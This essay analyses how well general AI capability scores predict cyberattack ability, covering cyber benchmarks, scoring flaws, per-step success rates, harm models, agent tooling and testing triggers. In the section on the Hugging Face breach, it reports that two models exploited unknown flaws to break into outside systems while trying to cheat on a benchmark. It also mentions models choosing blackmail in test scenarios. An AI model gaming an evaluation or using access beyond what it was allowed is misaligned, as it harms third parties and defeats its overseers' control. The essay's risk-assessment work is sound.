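| alias0 | 79% | 14% |

GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B scored almost the same on knowledge, but GPT-5 solved nearly three times as many exercises. The two alias models, which belong to the company that created the benchmark, show a similar difference. Cybench has fewer than 40 exercises, so neither difference is very precise, but both suggest that knowledge tests don't separate these models well.

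The general index would have been a better guide to how GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B compare at hacking. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index, while even a much larger Qwen3 model from the same release scores only 139.6. A security test can therefore be worse at predicting hacking ability than a score built mostly from other subjects. A specific measure helps only if it requires the skill an attacker would use.

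These models date from 2025, and newer ones have closed much of the practical gap. Epoch considers Cybench essentially saturated for Mythos Preview, meaning the model scores close to the maximum.

### How scoring affects knowledge tests

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, September 2026) gives another reason to be careful with security knowledge tests. The audit covered ten models on 23 tasks from eight benchmarks. Most of the tasks are questions and answers, and none requires the model to break into anything. One principal component explained 95% of the variance, which the researchers take to mean that nearly all the tasks measure the same broad ability.

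The 95% may show only that tasks which are easy or hard for one model are also easy or hard for the others, not that a model which is good at one task is good at the rest. The paper describes a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, and says that the researchers standardised the columns. Taken literally, this means that they compared the models' patterns of results across tasks, so a large first component would show that those patterns are similar.

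Other results in the paper fit this reading better. In each of two pairs of very similar tasks, the ten models ranked quite differently on one task than on the other, with rank correlations (Kendall's measure) of only 0.29 and 0.24. This would be surprising if a single ability explained 95% of the differences between models on all the tasks. Even if the usual interpretation is right, the general factor looks stronger because the models vary so widely, from small ones with 8 billion parameters to GPT-5.4.

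The audit's findings about scoring are clearer. One benchmark allowed GPT-5.4 only five tokens per answer, but the service that ran the model required at least 16. Every request failed, and the scoring program found a few accidental matches in the error messages, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With 16 tokens it scored 81.4%. Another benchmark excluded answers its program couldn't read, so Gemma-4 scored 100% after giving only two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct.

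Berriche and colleagues then reran the benchmarks with consistent rules for prompts, answer lengths and scoring. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. On MMLU's computer-security questions, the old and new rankings had a correlation of −0.47, so the order was closer to reversed than preserved. The set has only 100 questions, but the researchers found that sampling error could not explain the large changes in rank.

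A cyber score might disagree with a general score because the models differ in ability, or because one test scored them incorrectly. Practical exercises reduce scoring errors, since a program can check whether the model obtained a secret file, but they don't eliminate them. In ExploitGym, for example, some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so Epoch treats success on 65% of all the flaws as a perfect result. Epoch found that the Cyber-ECI results were not sensitive to this choice.

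### Finding flaws and writing exploits

An attacker usually has to find a flaw before writing an exploit for it. Epoch's evidence that Mythos Preview was a large advance is much stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws, because no benchmark for finding flaws in source code is still hard enough for the best models.

The main evidence about finding flaws comes from real software. The number of serious flaws made public across 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026, when Mythos Preview came out, and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

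Two cases support this explanation. AISLE, a startup, claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, received results from Mythos Preview that contained one minor flaw and four false alarms. Other AI tools had already searched curl, so there may have been little left to find.

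The advantage in writing exploits also makes searches for flaws more useful, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's main improvement in finding flaws may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter, which a count of flaws found would not measure.

Exploit scores can also obscure the difference between partial progress and full control. ExploitBench awards points for 16 capabilities that lead up to full control. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but neither ever gained full control. Partial credit helps researchers compare weak models and see progress early, but an attacker who needs full control gains little from partial progress.

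### Completing every step

Long operations add a further difficulty, because each step can fail. If a model succeeds at each step with probability *q*, the steps are independent, and any failure ends the attack, its chance of completing all *n* steps is

$$P(\text{complete}) = q^n$$

and the average number of steps it completes is

$$\text{average steps} = \frac{q\,(1-q^n)}{1-q}$$

For a 32-step attack, this gives:

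| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 95.8% | 25% | 17.0 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99.3% | 80% | 28.6 |

A small improvement in the success rate per step, from 95% to 98%, raises the rate of completing the whole task from 19% to 52%. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps corresponds to a success rate of about 95.8% per step, and the leading models' 28.5 to about 99.3%. At those rates, the leading models would fail about one sixth as often as Kimi K3 at each step.

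On the school competition problems, each point on the general index raised the logit of success by about 0.22. If the slope were the same for attack steps, a general score 4.5 points higher would multiply the odds of success at each step by 2.7. The difference between Kimi K3 and the leaders corresponds to a factor of about 6, so general capability would account for a bit more than half of the difference in logits. The slope for attack steps could be quite different, so this rough estimate shows only that a modest difference in general score can produce a large difference in completed steps.

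The steps of a real attack vary in difficulty. A model can also recover from some mistakes, while a single missing skill can stop it every time. Suppose a model attempts a 32-step attack and succeeds 99% of the time at 31 steps but only 10% of the time at the other. It completes the attack 7% of the time. A model with the same average success rate at every step would complete it 29% of the time. A general score, or even an average over many cyber tasks, could easily rate the two models as equals.

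Models seem to have specific weaknesses as attackers. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI notes that a model could stall because it lacks the hacking skill needed at that point or because it has trouble sustaining a long plan. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre saw performance fall sharply in reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code) and in managing several processes at once.

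The security company Irregular built *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark that distinguishes single tasks, sequences of tasks, and whole campaigns in which the attacker has to choose between several routes and recover from mistakes. Irregular argues that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk because they hide failures to combine skills. It seems more likely that these tests overestimate the risk, because a model that can do each task but can't combine them would be less capable in an attack than in the tests.

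Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports strong results for GPT-5.3-Codex on single tasks, but the model, which has a general score of 156.2, completed none of the scenarios. Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, which have general scores of about 153, also completed none. Claude Opus 4.8, which has a general score of 157.7, completed 16.6% of its attempts. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% and Mythos 5 completed 36.7%.

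The general score therefore differed between models while their scenario results were all zero, and it rose before the first successes appeared. But nobody could have used those zeros to estimate the score at which models would start to succeed. Testing the individual steps would give earlier warning, particularly if researchers reported the success rate at the hardest necessary step as well as the average.

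## From attack ability to danger

Even a reliable forecast of how often a model succeeds at attacks would leave open how much harm to expect from it. Harm also depends on how many people attack, how often they try and how much each success costs the victim. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine these factors by multiplying them:

$$\text{expected harm per year} = N \times f \times p \times D$$

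Here *N* is the number of attackers, *f* is the number of attempts each makes in a year, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the damage from each success.

The attack success rate is only one of the four factors that determine expected harm. Suppose 100 criminals each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. A better model that doubles the success rate raises this to $20 million. If it also doubles the number of criminals, because they need less skill, and the number of attempts each one makes, because it works faster, the harm rises to $80 million.

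### Mapping benchmark scores to harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They first estimated the harm without AI, using threat reports and past cases. Then they estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI with a certain score on Cybench or a similar benchmark, BountyBench. Nine security experts gave estimates for one kind of attack, and the researchers also tried using language models as simulated experts.

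With the AI available at the time, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor was the main cause in all of them, so even a perfect forecast of success rates would have missed much of the increase.

The experts disagreed more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. Capability tests don't measure those three factors. The experts also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. Cybench has since become too easy for the best models, so they fall at the end of the scale where the experts agreed least. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and there is little data on real harm from AI to check those figures against.

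### What tools add

A language model needs other software to run commands on a computer, and that software can matter as much as the choice of model. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (2026) compared ten models on the 200 challenges of NYU CTF Bench. CTF stands for capture the flag, an exercise in which the attacker has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a prepared system. Moving the models from Ubuntu, an ordinary operating system, to a version of Kali Linux with more than 100 security tools raised the success rate by 9.5 percentage points. That was more than the gap between the two best models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 59% and 52% of the challenges.

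Extra advice was less useful than extra tools. In a well-equipped environment, automatically written prompts and tips for each type of challenge often made results worse.

The program that organises a model's work also affects how well it attacks. *D-CIPHER* (2025) describes a system that divides an attack between a planner and several executors. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this system solved 19% of NYU CTF Bench, while an earlier system, EnIGMA, had solved 13.5% with the same model. On another set of challenges, the figures were 44% and 26%. A single general score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet can't account for either difference.

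Better tools may not help every model equally, so a general score may not put models in the right order. The results of the ten-model comparison depended partly on how well each model worked with the testing software, so different software could change the order. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted Cybench results from a general rating based on people's preferences between chatbots, and made one forecast for basic tools and prompts and another for carefully optimised ones. Making separate forecasts for basic and optimised tools seems right for attacks too.

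### From chatbots to agents

Two studies by the research organisation RAND show how quickly a change of tools and model can make a test result obsolete. The first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), asked 157 participants, ranging from novice to technical, to complete hacking challenges and gave half of them access to AI models. Access to AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed a whole attack, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants.

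Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. With about 78 people in each half and completion rates near 50%, a difference must be at least 22 percentage points for a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparisons among novices alone are even less sensitive.

The participants had used AI as a chatbot, mostly in late 2025. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands itself. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. They used simple prompts that required no knowledge of hacking, and intervened only when a process got stuck.

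General capability scores did little to predict the difference between the two studies' results. GPT-5, one of the models in the first study, scores 150 and Opus 4.6 scores 155, a gap of about four months of progress at the current rate. The change from chatbot to agent probably explains much of the difference in results, but the model changed too, and the two studies can't separate the two effects. Running GPT-5 as an agent on the same challenges would help separate them.

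### Capability and willingness

A capable model may refuse to attack, and a general capability score is a poor predictor of whether it will. Safety benchmarks are meant to measure this, but Richard Ren and colleagues warned in 2024 that apparent progress in safety can be hard to separate from gains in general capability. A model may get a better safety score because it interprets the test questions more accurately, even if it is no more likely to refuse harmful requests.

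In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the link between capability and safety scores depends heavily on how researchers score the safety test. They ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and says which are unsafe. MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's success rates on unsafe and harmless records, but only 0.16 with specificity, which is its success rate on harmless records alone.

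A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69 on the benchmark's headline metric, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

Several early correlations also disappeared as the researchers added models. The correlation between MMLU and specificity had been 0.85 among the first nine models. Among the first seven, models with higher specificity tended to score lower on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. That correlation fell from −0.64 to almost nothing (0.02) among 18 models. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so a study of a few attackers could easily find one that large by chance.

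AgentHarm comes closest of the four to testing willingness to attack, but it counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the second-worst score on GPQA. The model may have refused more often than the others, or it may have tried and failed.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often models chose blackmail or leaked information in fictional scenarios. Among the original 21 models, more capable ones behaved somewhat worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and good behaviour. The correlation was −0.16 among 40 models, but the interval for the change includes zero, so the relation may not have weakened. Differences between developers were much clearer. With capability held constant, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in models' ranks on this test, and more than half on a test of resistance to jailbreaks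 (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training). Those shares are imprecise because each developer contributed only a few models, but they suggest that a model's willingness to do harm depends more on how its developer trains it than on how capable it is.

### Why attackers may prefer a weaker model

Refusals slow attackers down without necessarily stopping them. In RAND's first study, half of the participants with AI access met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three times or more. Developers can also restrict access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their models' strongest hacking abilities. An attacker may then choose a cheap, weaker model without such restrictions.

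Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a capability test identifies a hazard but leaves out most of what determines how often criminals will use it and how much damage they will do. Their example is phishing, which uses fraudulent emails to obtain passwords or money. Writing the emails was probably never the main obstacle. Language models could already write them in 2023, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing reports that year, and another organisation's count fell sharply after a provider of free web addresses closed.

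Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt AI when it cuts costs, reaches more victims, requires less expertise or helps to evade defences. Attacks reported in 2026 fit that expectation. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated hacking software with cheap open models, or with other models accessed through illegal resellers. They exploited familiar weaknesses, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently.

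A less capable model can do more harm than a more capable one if attackers can use it more often. If attackers can make only 10 attempts with a restricted model that succeeds 40% of the time, they can expect 4 successes. If they can make 1,000 attempts with an open model that succeeds 5% of the time, they can expect 50. Ranking the two models by general score, or even by hacking ability, would still put the restricted model first.

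### The state of defences

The same hacking ability is also more dangerous against a neglected system than against a well-maintained one. Liu, Huang and colleagues' *PACEbench* found in October 2025 that none of seven leading models could get past the defences in its tests, but that result is now out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices while attempting Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which tests models on real systems with their normal protections in place. In December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, which contains no deliberately planted flaw.

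Defenders use the same abilities to find and repair flaws. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. In early November 2026, experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The NCSC later reported more AI-assisted attacks, but those attacks used old weaknesses that organisations had failed to fix.

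Any fixed conversion from capability score to harm will go out of date. A model with a score of 155 could become less dangerous as organisations repair the flaws it can exploit, or more dangerous as criminals build better tools around it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The models used at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that this level of ability should not have surprised anyone. Leading models had already found flaws in real software, written exploits for them and taken over realistic simulated networks.

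Epoch published the argument a day after the disclosure, when the outcome was known, but it cites older results from cybersecurity tests. Sol scored far above the earlier trend on Epoch's cybersecurity index, while its general score of 161.1 was unremarkable. The general trend had already reached about 159.5 in early April, before Sol's predecessor GPT-5.5 came out, so Sol was at most about six weeks ahead of the trend. The general score is uncertain by about three points either way, and the unreleased model was more capable than Sol. Still, anyone who followed only the general index would have had little reason to single out Sol as unusually strong at hacking.

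The cybersecurity tests suggested that the models could carry out the breach, but no measure of ability could have shown that they would do it to get a better benchmark result. Epoch says the breach would have been a serious crime if a person had committed it.

### What companies measure now

Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the levels of cyber risk at which member companies require extra testing or safeguards. Most companies define these levels by what a model can do, but Meta defines its levels by outcomes such as the complete takeover of a well-protected corporate network. Two recurring concerns are whether a model lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and whether it can complete an attack without human help. None of the listed levels is defined by a general capability score.

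These definitions take a lot of judgement to apply. For example, a model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, which GPT-6 Astra met, by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real world critical systems" without human intervention. Testers have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a system must be to count as "hardened".

General measures have a larger role in proposals to slow AI development. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. This is a measure of how badly a model predicts text, taken before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit.

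OpenAI's own models illustrate the main one. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives these figures from Kaplan's article, with scores from Anthropic's version of the general index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | General score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. A general capability score could similarly fail to reflect intensive training on hacking.

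According to Faisal, Kaplan prefers a combination of three measures: a general score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, tests of whether models can evade safety monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. None of them directly measures the ability to attack people or outside computer systems. They fit Kaplan's main concern, which is AI that improves itself without human oversight, but a limit designed to address that concern can't replace cybersecurity tests.

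### A general score as a trigger for full testing

Full testing is expensive, so a general score could help developers decide which models need it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar procedure, in which developers would first check how much computing power they used to train a model, then compare it with a reference model to see whether its relevant general capability has changed materially.

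The first step could exclude important models from testing. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a threshold at that level would have exempted them.

A general score would do better. A trigger at 155 on Epoch's index would have selected Claude Opus 4.6, which solved RAND's challenges, and GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, which both completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack at least once. But 155 is easy to choose after seeing the results.

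How many dangerous models such a trigger would miss depends on how closely general scores correlate with attack ability. In this illustration, the dangerous models are the tenth with the highest attack ability, and ability and general scores are assumed to jointly follow a normal distribution. Panfilov and colleagues found the two correlations in the table for attacks on other models, the first for several methods together and the second for a single method.

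| Correlation | Dangerous models found by testing the top fifth on general score | Share of all models to test to find 95% of the dangerous ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 89% | 27% |
| 0.67 | 66% | 55% |

With the lower correlation, testing the top fifth of models misses a third of the dangerous ones. Finding nearly all of them requires testing more than half of all models, so a trigger would save little work.

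The dangerous models that fall below the trigger would mostly be specialised ones, which attackers have good reason to look for. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes an environment for training models on hacking challenges. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, the co-founder of the security company Armadin said that its agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, through additional training and human expertise. Such training might hardly change a general score, so if the original model was below the trigger, the specialised version would probably be below it too.

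Developers could also deliberately keep a score low. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that avoided the letter Z entirely could still be extremely capable, yet it would score infinitely badly at predicting text. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

The harm from missing a dangerous model depends on whether the developer can correct the mistake. A company can add safeguards to a model on its own servers or withdraw access, but it can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded. If full testing costs $100,000 and would prevent $20 million of harm from a dangerous model, it is worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.5%. A low general score would rarely be enough to show that the chance is below 0.5% for an open model, because anyone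 can train it further.

A short hacking test would be a better first filter. RAND's whole set of challenges cost less than $20 to run, so developers could give something similar to every model. The test is too easy to distinguish between the strongest models, but a first filter doesn't need to do that. Developers could give full tests to any model that passes, has a high general score, or has special training in security. They would also need to repeat the short test when better tools appear, since a model that fails as a chatbot may pass as an agent.

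Waiting until just before release to test attack ability would be too late for some models. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was still unreleased, and the breach happened during a cybersecurity test. Developers therefore need to estimate a new model's attack ability before they let it use tools on a network with any connection to the internet.
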